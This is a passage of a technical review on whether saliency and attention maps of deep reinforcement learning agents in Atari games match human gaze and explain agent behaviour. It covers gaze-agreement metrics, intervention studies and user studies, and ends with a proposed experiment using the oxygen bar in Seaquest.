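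Nikulin and colleagues tested attention maps on an earlier release of the dataset, with 44 hours of play. They ran their trained agents on the recorded human games and compared each map with the players' fixations, the points where their eyes rested. Each input to these agents combines eight frames from a stretch of 16, so the researchers pooled the fixations from all eight. At 20 frames a second, 16 frames last 0.8 seconds, long enough for a player to look at several things.

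### Three measures of agreement

Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) measures how bright the map is at the fixated pixels, compared with the rest of the map:

$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,\hat s_i}{\sum_i f_i}, \qquad \hat s_i = \frac{s_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $s_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation, and $f_i$ is the number of fixations on that pixel. Suppose a map has four pixels with values 0, 0, 0 and 4. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. A fixation on the bright pixel scores $(4-1)/1.73 = 1.73$, and a fixation on any other pixel scores $(0-1)/1.73 = -0.58$. Fixations spread evenly over the four pixels would average zero, which is the chance level.

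Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence treats the fixations and the map as two probability distributions, $\bar f$ and $\bar s$, and measures how far apart they are:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_i \bar f_i \log\frac{\bar f_i}{\bar s_i}$$

Lower scores on this measure are better. Nikulin and colleagues first blur the fixations with a Gaussian 5 pixels wide, because single points rarely coincide with anything. The measure heavily penalises a map that is dark where people looked. If the fixation probabilities for four pixels are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, a uniform map scores 0.45. A map with 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.97 scores slightly worse, at 0.46, although it gives the most weight to the pixel people looked at most.

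Shuffled AUC corrects for people's tendency to look at some parts of the screen more than others in every frame. It is the probability that the map is brighter at a pixel people look at in the current frame than at a pixel they looked at in some other frame. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect map scores 1. A map that always highlights the middle of the screen gets about 0.5, however often people look there.

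### Five attention agents

Nikulin and colleagues scored five designs on five games. One, DAQN, is their version of Sorokin and colleagues' agent with the recurrent memory removed. The others are the region-sensitive agent and three versions of FLS. The first table gives their NSS scores, and the second gives their shuffled AUC scores.

| NSS | DAQN | Region-sensitive | Sparse FLS | Sparse FLS, pooled | Dense FLS |
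|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.344 | 0.947 | 0.510 | 0.747 | 1.385 |
| Enduro | 0.586 | 0.922 | 1.588 | 0.251 | 0.629 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.881 | 0.943 | 0.631 | 0.621 | −0.136 |
| Seaquest | 0.334 | 0.955 | 0.556 | 0.286 | 0.797 |
| Space Invaders | 1.899 | 1.775 | 1.664 | 1.569 | −0.230 |

| Shuffled AUC | DAQN | Region-sensitive | Sparse FLS | Sparse FLS, pooled | Dense FLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
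| Breakout | 0.758 | 0.654 | 0.530 | 0.612 | 0.698 |
| Enduro | 0.527 | 0.552 | 0.530 | 0.536 | 0.579 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.604 | 0.629 | 0.520 | 0.524 | 0.610 |
| Seaquest | 0.502 | 0.629 | 0.453 | 0.486 | 0.693 |
| Space Invaders | 0.679 | 0.678 | 0.656 | 0.660 | 0.419 |

No design is best in every game. On all three measures, DAQN is best in Space Invaders and the region-sensitive agent is best in Ms. Pac-Man. In the other games, the best design depends on the measure. The region-sensitive agent is the most consistent because it is the only one that scores clearly above chance in every game in both tables.

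Nikulin and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that all the models do better than random. Dense FLS has a negative NSS in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. Its results vary so much that it may really be at chance in both games, but that would still be no better than random. Sparse FLS has a shuffled AUC of 0.453 in Seaquest, with a spread of only 0.027, and the pooled version is also below 0.5. In Enduro, the pooled version has a KL divergence of 4.75, while a uniform map would score about 4.4 at most.

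The way the maps are drawn may also inflate the NSS of Sparse FLS, because the squares representing the attention weights overlap most in the middle of the screen. Even if all 49 weights were equal, so that the layer favoured no location, a fixation in the central 36×36 pixels would score between 1.2 and 2.7. *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning* (Krauss and Yairi, 2025) found that gaze in Enduro concentrates near the centre, so the overlap matters in that game. Sparse FLS has the best NSS of the five designs in Enduro, but its shuffled AUC, which discounts a preference for the centre, is only 0.530.

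For comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored three other ways of predicting gaze: a neural network trained on the eye-tracking data, a map of optical flow (how fast each part of the image is moving), and the Itti–Koch model, which highlights strong contrasts in colour, brightness and orientation. The table compares their NSS with that of the best of the five attention agents in each game.

| NSS | Best attention agent | Optical flow | Itti–Koch | Trained gaze network |
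|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.39 | 2.24 | −0.05 | 6.15 |
| Enduro | 1.59 | 0.61 | −0.25 | 8.42 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.94 | 1.02 | −0.38 | 4.67 |
| Seaquest | 0.96 | 1.73 | −0.26 | 6.35 |
| Space Invaders | 1.90 | 0.85 | −0.28 | 6.57 |

The comparison is rough, because the two groups used different releases of the data and only Nikulin and colleagues pooled fixations over eight frames. Still, in three of the five games, highlighting all movement matched human gaze better than every attention agent did. The trained network did far better than either. Part of the gap arises because the attention maps are coarse. If Sparse FLS put all its weight on one location, its map would be a single square covering 18% of the screen, and it would score only 2.1 even if every fixation fell inside that square.

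All five designs have built-in attention. Nikulin and colleagues did not score any gradient or perturbation maps, so their results cannot show which kind of map is closer to human gaze.

### Perturbation maps during training

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared human gaze with agents' perturbation maps in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this is one of only two earlier studies to analyse agents' saliency maps quantitatively and systematically.

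They trained PPO agents on six Atari games, with five random seeds for each, and made saliency maps with the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. For each game, they took 100 frames from a trained agent's play. Nobody had recorded human gaze on those frames, so they trained a network on Atari-HEAD to predict where a person would look. They then computed the correlation between the blur map and the predicted gaze map. The gaze network's predictions had a correlation of 0.562 with real human gaze data.

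The average correlation between the agents' maps and predicted human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it. Untrained agents therefore already showed more than half of the final correlation, probably because blurring a conspicuous object changes the output of almost any network. The maps of agents trained from different seeds were much more similar to each other, with an average correlation of 0.924.

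Guo and colleagues also found that the maps became more human-like as the agents' scores improved. Across ten points in training, the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.813. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, which weakens this evidence. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps became more human-like even though the agents never scored a point.

Comparing different trained agents avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues collected agents trained with several other algorithms and found that the better players tended to have more human-like maps. The correlation averaged 0.631 over five games, ranging from 0.298 in Frostbite (not statistically significant) to 0.927 in Ms. Pac-Man.

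They then varied the discount factor, which sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. The maps were most human-like at 0.9, below the usual 0.99. In Breakout, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 depended mainly on the ball, while one with 0.9999 depended on the display of remaining lives. People care about remaining lives too, but they can remember how many they have and rarely need to look. The 0.9999 agent's map agrees less with human gaze, but there is no reason to think it is less accurate.

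Guo and colleagues also used gaze to diagnose mistakes. They compared 100 frames from just before the agent lost a life with ordinary frames. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's map was less human-like before a mistake, which they interpret as a failure to notice the right objects. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, it was more human-like, which they interpret as noticing the right objects but choosing the wrong action. Krauss and Yairi summarise this study as finding that agents fail more often when their attention diverges from human gaze, but the opposite happened in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest.

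The diagnosis is plausible, but differences between the frames could also explain the result. Just before Ms. Pac-Man dies, a ghost is next to her, and having such an obvious object to respond to could by itself raise agreement between the person and the agent. A better test would compare these frames with equally dangerous ones that the agent survived.

### Why the two studies are hard to compare

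It is tempting to use the two studies to decide whether attention maps or perturbation maps are closer to human gaze, but they differ in almost every respect:

| | Nikulin and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | Attention weights | Blur maps of the policy |
| Frames | From human games | Mainly from the agents' own games |
| Gaze | Recorded, pooled over eight frames | Mainly predicted by a network |
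| Measures | NSS, KL divergence, shuffled AUC | Correlation, KL divergence |
| Games in both studies | Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest | Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest |

An NSS of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.3 are on different scales, and converting one to the other requires the original maps. Both studies report KL divergence, but one computes it against recorded fixations and the other mainly against a network's smoother prediction of gaze.

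Agreement between the maps and human gaze also depends on which frames are used. Sparse FLS averages 2,440 points in Seaquest, while the Atari-HEAD players averaged 52,774, so many of the human frames come from stages that the agent never reaches. Guo and colleagues tested their agents on such late-game frames. Agreement with predicted human gaze fell in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where new objects appear, and rose in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, where familiar objects become faster and more numerous.

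They also repeated their training and discount-factor experiments with recorded fixations on frames from human play, and the main trends held. But they did not test any agents with built-in attention. A fair comparison would use one agent with an attention layer and score its attention maps and post-hoc saliency maps against the same fixations on the same frames.

### Clicks and moving eyes

An earlier study used judgements instead of eye movements. In *Learning to predict where to look in interactive environments*, Sajad Mousavi and colleagues asked three people to practise five Atari games and then watch slowed-down videos of an agent playing. The viewers clicked where they thought a player should look. The clicks show what the viewers judged important on reflection, which may differ from where they would look while playing.

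The agent's attention map had an NSS of 1.33 in Breakout, 0.85 in Pong, 0.70 in Enduro, 0.57 in Seaquest and 0.19 in Phoenix. Mousavi and colleagues report that it did better than the Itti–Koch model in all five games, but in their table the Itti–Koch model did better in Phoenix, with an NSS of 0.27 and a higher AUC.

A more recent agent has to move its gaze, as people do. Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Eyes*, divide the screen into a 5×5 grid and let the agent see one cell at a time. At each step, the agent chooses a game action and the next cell to look at, and it receives a penalty for large eye movements. Early in a Seaquest game, the overall map of where the agent looked was similar to the human one, but the order and timing were different. In one scene from Asterix, the agent kept looking at an empty part of the screen while its character was in the opposite corner. Lorenz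 and colleagues conclude that saliency maps alone can hide fundamentally different ways of looking.

Other researchers now train models to match human gaze. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) trains a model that interprets video from a head-mounted camera. The share of the model's ten most attended image patches that fell within the human gaze region rose from 42% to 68%. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) applies the same idea to robots. For such models, agreement with gaze shows that the training worked but is not an independent check on the maps.

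### Is gaze a good standard?

The main argument for comparing maps with human gaze is that eye-tracking data is independent of any saliency method, as long as nobody has trained the agent or tuned the method to match it. The insertion test, by contrast, may favour perturbation maps. Comparing maps with gaze also gives a numerical score instead of an impression from a few selected frames.

Gaze also contains information about how to play. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to imitate human players and gave some of them a second copy of the image, masked to emphasise where a person would look. This raised the score in 19 of 20 games, by 115% on average. Breakout accounts for much of that gain, but the average across the other games is about 61%.

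However, people also use information from outside the spot they are looking at. They notice things at the edge of their vision without moving their eyes, which psychologists call covert attention, and they remember things they saw earlier. To measure how much this matters, Krauss and Yairi trained one network to find the parts of the screen that best predict a human player's next action, and another to predict where the player had looked over the previous three seconds. When each network kept 16% of the image features, those kept by the first predicted human actions significantly better.

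They then trained agents on only the features each network kept. Agents given the action-predicting features did about as well as agents given everything, or slightly better. Agents given only the gazed-at features did badly in all six games, and in five they did worse than agents given the features the first network had marked as less important. The test is severe because it removes everything outside the gaze region, whereas Zhang and colleagues also kept the full image. But the result suggests that a map could match human gaze perfectly and still leave out much of what a player needs.

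There is even less reason to expect agents' maps to match human gaze. A person sees fine detail only near the point of fixation, but an Atari agent normally receives the whole screen at the same resolution. It can use the score display, the number of lives or a fixed decoration without losing detail elsewhere. If it does, a faithful map will highlight those features and match gaze less well than a less faithful map that highlights only the ball and the paddle.

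Zhang and colleagues use optical flow and a trained gaze network as baselines. Both are computed without reference to an agent, so neither can be faithful to one. Yet the gaze network matches human gaze far better than any of the five attention agents, and optical flow does so in three games out of five. Agreement with gaze therefore measures how plausible a map is to people, and a method could score very well on it while revealing nothing about the agent.

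Disagreement is still useful for deciding what to investigate. Guo and colleagues recommend looking at the frames where an agent's map differs most from human gaze, forming a hypothesis about what the agent is using, and changing the game to test it.

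## Can a saliency map show why an agent acted?

A saliency map can suggest why an agent acted, but testing the suggestion requires changing the game and observing what the agent does. Atrey and colleagues found that researchers rarely ran such tests. When Atrey's team tested three explanations this way, none was well supported.

### Claims based on saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about Atari agents, each using saliency maps as evidence, from 11 papers in a pool of 90.

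| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims tested further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object masking | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims treat bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also explain what the agent was doing. The sample is lopsided, with 17 claims from Yang and colleagues and 8 from Greydanus and colleagues. All 11 papers date from 2015 to 2019, so the survey describes early practice in a small field.

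Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet next to its usual route, and the agent did not collect it. They also turned a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air, so they watched it play more episodes and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

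Five of the nine attention claims come from Mott and colleagues, including those about trip wires and scanning for routes, and four come from Nikulin and colleagues. The survey counts none of them as tested. However, Mott and colleagues' experiment with a fish pasted into Seaquest provides some evidence about the most general claim, that the agent attends to enemies and other relevant objects.

Some claims are too vague to test. One paper says of a diver in Seaquest that the agent "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could ever refute a misunderstanding. The claim becomes testable if it says, for example, that the agent shoots at divers as often as at enemies. They recommend a standard form:

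$$\{\text{concepts } X\}\ \text{are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\},\ \text{resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

In the Breakout tunnel example, the claim is that the bricks are salient ($X$), the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel ($R$), and it moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel ($B$). The saliency map is evidence for $X$ and a video of the game is evidence for $B$, but nobody observes $R$ directly. $R$ is the part viewers are most likely to fill in from their own knowledge of the game.

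### Three kinds of intervention

To test such a claim, researchers have to change something about the concept and see whether the agent responds as the claim predicts. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

| Intervention | Changes the pixels | Changes the game state | Changes the concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise that a person can't see |
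| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes, unintentionally | Teleporting the agent to a new position |

Most perturbation maps are made by distorting the frame, for example by blurring a patch of it. The game would never draw a blurred patch, so the network's response to it may reveal little about how the agent plays. Atrey and colleagues instead used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object and let the game draw the frame.

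Whether a change is a fair test depends on the claim being tested. Moving the bricks sideways in Breakout preserves the tunnel, so it fairly tests whether the agent recognises tunnels. But it also changes the distance from the ball to the tunnel, which makes it a fat-hand intervention if the claim is about aiming. Atrey and colleagues therefore ran a second version that also moved the ball and the paddle.

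### A tunnel, a score display and five enemies

Atrey and colleagues used A2C, an actor-critic method, to train agents without memory on Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Ms. Pac-Man. They then made Jacobian, perturbation and object-masking saliency maps for these agents.

In a Breakout experiment, researchers shifted the whole wall of bricks sideways in small steps. The tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. If the map were bright because the agent had recognised a tunnel, the brightness should have followed the tunnel. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original pattern.

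This is good evidence against the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are, but a narrower claim could still be true. An agent that always digs on the same side during training may have learned to aim there. Its fully connected layers have separate parameters for each location, so this behavior need not carry over to tunnels elsewhere.

The second case study began with a surprise. In Amidar, the score display was often as salient as the player's character. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to its route, since the game is deterministic and a given score tends to come up at the same point. To test this, Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways:

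- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The changes reduced the agent's reward to different degrees, usually because the agent died earlier, but the saliency of the display stayed close to its original level. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour. The map correctly showed that the display mattered to the agent, but not which changes to the display would hurt its performance.

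They also correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency, and for the object maps the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. All but one of these are described as insignificant in the paper's text, but the appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The p-values are not very informative, because the calculation assumes that 1,000 successive time steps are independent. The researchers also set saliency to zero after the agent died, which by itself would tend to make saliency and reward fall together.

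For the third case study, Atrey and colleagues noticed that enemies near the player in Amidar seemed brighter in the saliency maps, and asked whether the agent had learned to identify close enemies and avoid them. They measured the correlation between distance and saliency in 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the enemies closer or further away and measured it again. A negative correlation means that closer enemies were brighter.

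| Enemy | Object map, normal play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, normal play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

(The paper prints −0.298 for enemy 2 in the first column, but its p-value of 0.35 fits −0.03.)

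Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for any kind of map. This is roughly right for the object maps, except for enemy 4. In the blur maps, however, all five enemies were brighter when they were closer, which is very unlikely to be chance. The pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, which suggests that something other than distance produced it, such as where in the maze close encounters tend to happen. Only enemy 1 still showed a clear effect, but it also had the largest sample, so the others could still have a weak effect.

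The first and third case studies measured how the map changed, but not what the agent did. If an enemy next to the player is no brighter on the map than a distant one, the agent may not recognise that the enemy is close, or it may recognise this without the map showing it. Checking whether the agent turns away would distinguish between these possibilities. The two studies are therefore better evidence against reading explanations into maps than about what the agents had learned.

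### Would attention maps do better?

Atrey and colleagues did not test attention maps, so whether their results apply to built-in maps depends on how each agent computes its attention weights.

The Breakout result may not carry over to built-in attention. Pham and Cangelosi's IFE scores each patch of the screen separately and in the same way, so if the bricks move sideways by exactly one patch, their scores move with them. The attention map would therefore pass the tunnel test because of how the network is built, even if the later layers did not use the tunnel at all. In Mott and colleagues' S3TA, the result would depend on the attention head. A head that selects objects by appearance could follow the tunnel, while one that selects a fixed place would stay where it was.

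The Amidar score result is more likely to carry over. If an attention head always attends to the score display, its map would be equally bright there whatever the score, even though the score could change how the agent played.

It is hard to predict how much attention weight the enemies would get. Softmax weights also depend on the rest of the screen, so even an agent that avoids close enemies might not give them more weight.

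Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well for repeated interventions on agents with memory, because traces of one change could remain in memory and affect the agent's response to the next. One solution would be to save the agent's memory before the first change and restore it before each new one.

### Measuring saliency for whole objects

Charlotte Beylier and colleagues respond to these criticisms with a more systematic method in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, released in November 2025 and since revised. They profile how much saliency each object receives, mainly using relevance propagation, and compare these profiles between agents trained under different conditions. They then check the differences with other saliency methods and behavioural tests.

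Because the frames stay the same throughout training, any change in an agent's profile must come from the network's weights. Using the same frames also makes comparisons between agents fairer. Larger objects tend to receive more saliency, and when the researchers doubled the size of the ball in Pong, its share of the saliency was higher even before training. But this bias affects all agents similarly if they see the same objects.

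In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: DQN, a variant of it called QR-DQN, A2C and PPO. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in the DQN and QR-DQN agents but only about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents. If the agents really relied on the bricks to this extent, changing the bricks' colour should hurt the first two more. The researchers measured the relative change in reward:

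$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{normal}}}{r_{\text{normal}}}$$

A $\Delta r$ of −1 means that the agent no longer scores at all. $\Delta r$ approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks altered a similar number of pixels but had no measurable effect on any of the four agents. QR-DQN normally scored about 400 points, as did A2C and PPO, so comparing their normal scores would not have revealed its weakness.

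The experiment does not show what the agents used the bricks for. They may have used them to aim, or the unfamiliar brightness may have disrupted the features they used to track the ball.

Part of the difference between algorithms comes from the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN repeatedly learn from. With larger buffers, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better when the bricks changed colour. The effect on QR-DQN was weaker, and there were only three agents for each buffer size.

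A second set of experiments used a custom version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, only the first ball affected the reward. In the other, the agent also gained a point each time it hit the second ball and lost one each time it missed. Agents in the first variant had more saliency on the first ball, and those in the second had more on the second ball. Beylier and colleagues then ran 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency. Agents that earned nothing from the second ball still had some saliency on it and sometimes went for it.

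Beylier and colleagues attribute the change in saliency to the rewards, but some of it could come from the second ball's movement. According to the appendix, that ball bounced off the opponent's paddle in the first variant and passed through it in the second.

The third set of experiments used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The agents relied more on proprioception, the sense of the arm's own position and movement, than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm at random. The buttons had higher saliency for these new agents (p = 0.009, with ten agents in each group).

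However, the agents with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for those with fixed buttons. The difference in saliency could therefore reflect skill, because the experiment compares agents that had learned the task with agents that mostly had not. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones and check whether they still press the old positions.

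The researchers repeated their main analyses with gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of the blur method:

| Finding | Relevance propagation | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN and QR-DQN favour the bricks in Breakout | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bricks have a small share for A2C and PPO | Yes | Yes | Larger share | Yes |
| The favoured ball in Pong depends on the variant | Yes, most clearly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
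| Most saliency falls on labelled objects in Pong | Yes | No | No | No |
| Moving buttons receive more saliency | Yes | Higher average, but inconclusive | Not tested | Not tested |

The methods agreed more on comparisons between agents than on how much any one object mattered. In custom Pong, every method except relevance propagation put more than 60% of the saliency on the background. SmoothGrad also gave the bricks a larger share in the A2C and PPO agents, although recolouring the bricks barely affected those agents. Someone using SmoothGrad alone might have expected them to be more fragile than they were. None of these experiments used an agent with built-in attention.

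### Do saliency maps help people understand agents?

Researchers have also tested whether saliency maps help people describe an agent or predict its actions. In the Breakout study by Greydanus and colleagues, the maps helped some of the 31 students recognise the agent that cheated by reading extra pixels. The students were also asked what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. For the cheating agent, 68% named the ball after watching plain videos, and 68% named the extra pixels after watching videos with saliency maps.

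This was an easy case for a saliency map, because the agent was using something in a place where nothing should matter. The maps helped less when Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people to predict Ms. Pac-Man's next move. All of them watched short clips of the game, then half saw screenshots of the last frames and half saw object maps of the same frames. The screenshot group predicted 56.5% of moves correctly, and the object-map group predicted 58.0%. The uncertainty in the difference is about 7 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

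Results differed between situations, which the averages don't show. In one clip, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or keep going down towards some pellets. Of the people with screenshots, 75% expected her to go for the cherry, but 60% of those with maps correctly predicted that she would keep going down. In another clip, the screenshot group did better. The people with maps saw no walls and could not tell what each object was, so showing both pictures together might have worked better than either alone.

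The largest of these studies is by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They recruited 124 students who had never taken a course in artificial intelligence and showed them an agent playing a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four objects. The students predicted its choice, then saw what it did, along with one of four kinds of explanation:

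- no explanation
- saliency maps, made by changing properties such as an object's health or whether it was a friend or an enemy
- reward bars, which showed how much of each type of reward the agent expected from each action
- both the maps and the bars

At the end, the students described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. Students who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, students who saw reward bars scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The difference for saliency maps was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.086), and saliency maps accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores.

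Anderson and colleagues suggest that saliency maps and reward bars each have their own strengths. For example, all eight students who noticed that the agent was unduly afraid of harming its allies had seen reward bars. The evidence for saliency maps is weaker. Of the 15 students who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps. About half of all the students had seen maps, so 10 or more of the 15 would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time.

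More explanation did not always improve predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the students with both explanations were the least accurate and those with none were the most accurate. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. One student complained that working out the main factor from "the maps and bars" was confusing.

The instructions described the maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which may have led students who took the comparison literally to conclude that the agent could not see the dark parts of the screen. The maps actually measured how much the agent's predictions changed when an object's properties changed.

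All three studies used perturbation maps, so they do not show whether people understand attention maps any better. The comparison with eyes fits attention maps better than perturbation maps, but it would still mislead people, since an agent can respond to something that appears in a dark region of the map.

### Testing one claim from an attention map

One of the untested claims in the survey by Atrey and colleagues is a good candidate for a full test. Nikulin and colleagues describe a Dense FLS agent playing Seaquest. As the oxygen bar at the bottom of the screen runs low, the attention map becomes bright around it and the submarine rises for air. In the standard form, the claim is:

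- $X$: the oxygen bar is salient.
- $R$: the agent has learned to read how much oxygen is left from the length of the bar.
- $B$: the submarine surfaces when the bar is short.

The same video has other possible explanations. The submarine may rise to avoid enemies, and the bar may just happen to be short when it does. The attention layer may respond to the bar even though the bar has no effect on the layers that choose the action. The policy and the estimate of future reward share one attention map in this agent, so the bar may also affect only the estimate. An internal clock is not a plausible explanation, because the agent has no memory beyond the few frames in its input.

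The researcher first collects frames in which the bar is almost empty and the submarine is about to rise, then replaces the bar in each with a full one copied from another frame. The copied bar looks exactly as the game would draw it, which avoids the main weakness of blurring. The agent's input combines eight frames, so the researcher has to replace the bar in all of them, or the short bar would still be visible in the older ones.

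A control is needed as well, because any change to that part of the screen might disturb the agent. The researcher can fill the missing part of the bar with a shade that the bar never has. This alters the same pixels without making the bar look longer to a person. If $p$ is the total probability of all the actions that move the submarine up, the effect of the bar's length is

$$E = p_{\text{control}} - p_{\text{full bar}}$$

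The claim implies that $E$ is large and positive, so it is wrong if $E$ is close to zero, however bright the map is around the bar. The researcher should decide in advance how large $E$ has to be, for instance by requiring that the full bar at least halve the probability of rising.

In the second step, the researcher does the reverse, taking frames in which the tank is full and the submarine is well below the surface, and pasting in an almost empty bar. The submarine should now rise although it doesn't need air. The researcher can also paste in bars of intermediate length. If the agent reads the amount of oxygen, the probability of rising should increase as the bar gets shorter.

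Next, the researcher pastes a full oxygen bar into every frame as the game continues. The real oxygen keeps running down, so an agent that relies on the bar should stay underwater until it suffocates. If it does, its behavior would be hard to explain other than by reliance on the bar. Itaya and colleagues' experiment with a pasted oxygen gauge was a shorter version of this test on a different agent.

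The test should include several independently trained agents. If the bar had no effect and each agent were equally likely to shift either way, the chance that five agents would all shift in the predicted direction would be 1 in 32.

The researcher should record the attention weights around the bar along with the actions, since the two need not change together:

| Attention around the pasted bar | Submarine's response | Interpretation |
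|---|---|---|
| Changes with its length | Changes with its length | The claim survives |
| Changes with its length | Does not change | The attention layer responds to the bar, but the bar does not control surfacing |
| Does not change | Changes with its length | The agent uses the bar, but the brightness of the map does not indicate low oxygen |
| Does not change | Does not change | Something else caused both the brightness and the rise |

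In the second case, the researcher can check whether the agent's value estimate changed. If it did, the map was highlighting something the agent uses to predict reward rather than to steer.

Even if the claim survives, the shift of attention may not have caused the submarine to rise. To test this, the researcher can paste an almost empty oxygen bar into the frames with a full tank while holding the attention weights at their original values. If the submarine no longer rises, the agent needed the extra attention to respond to the bar. If it still rises, the agent was already getting enough information about the oxygen when that part of the map was dark.
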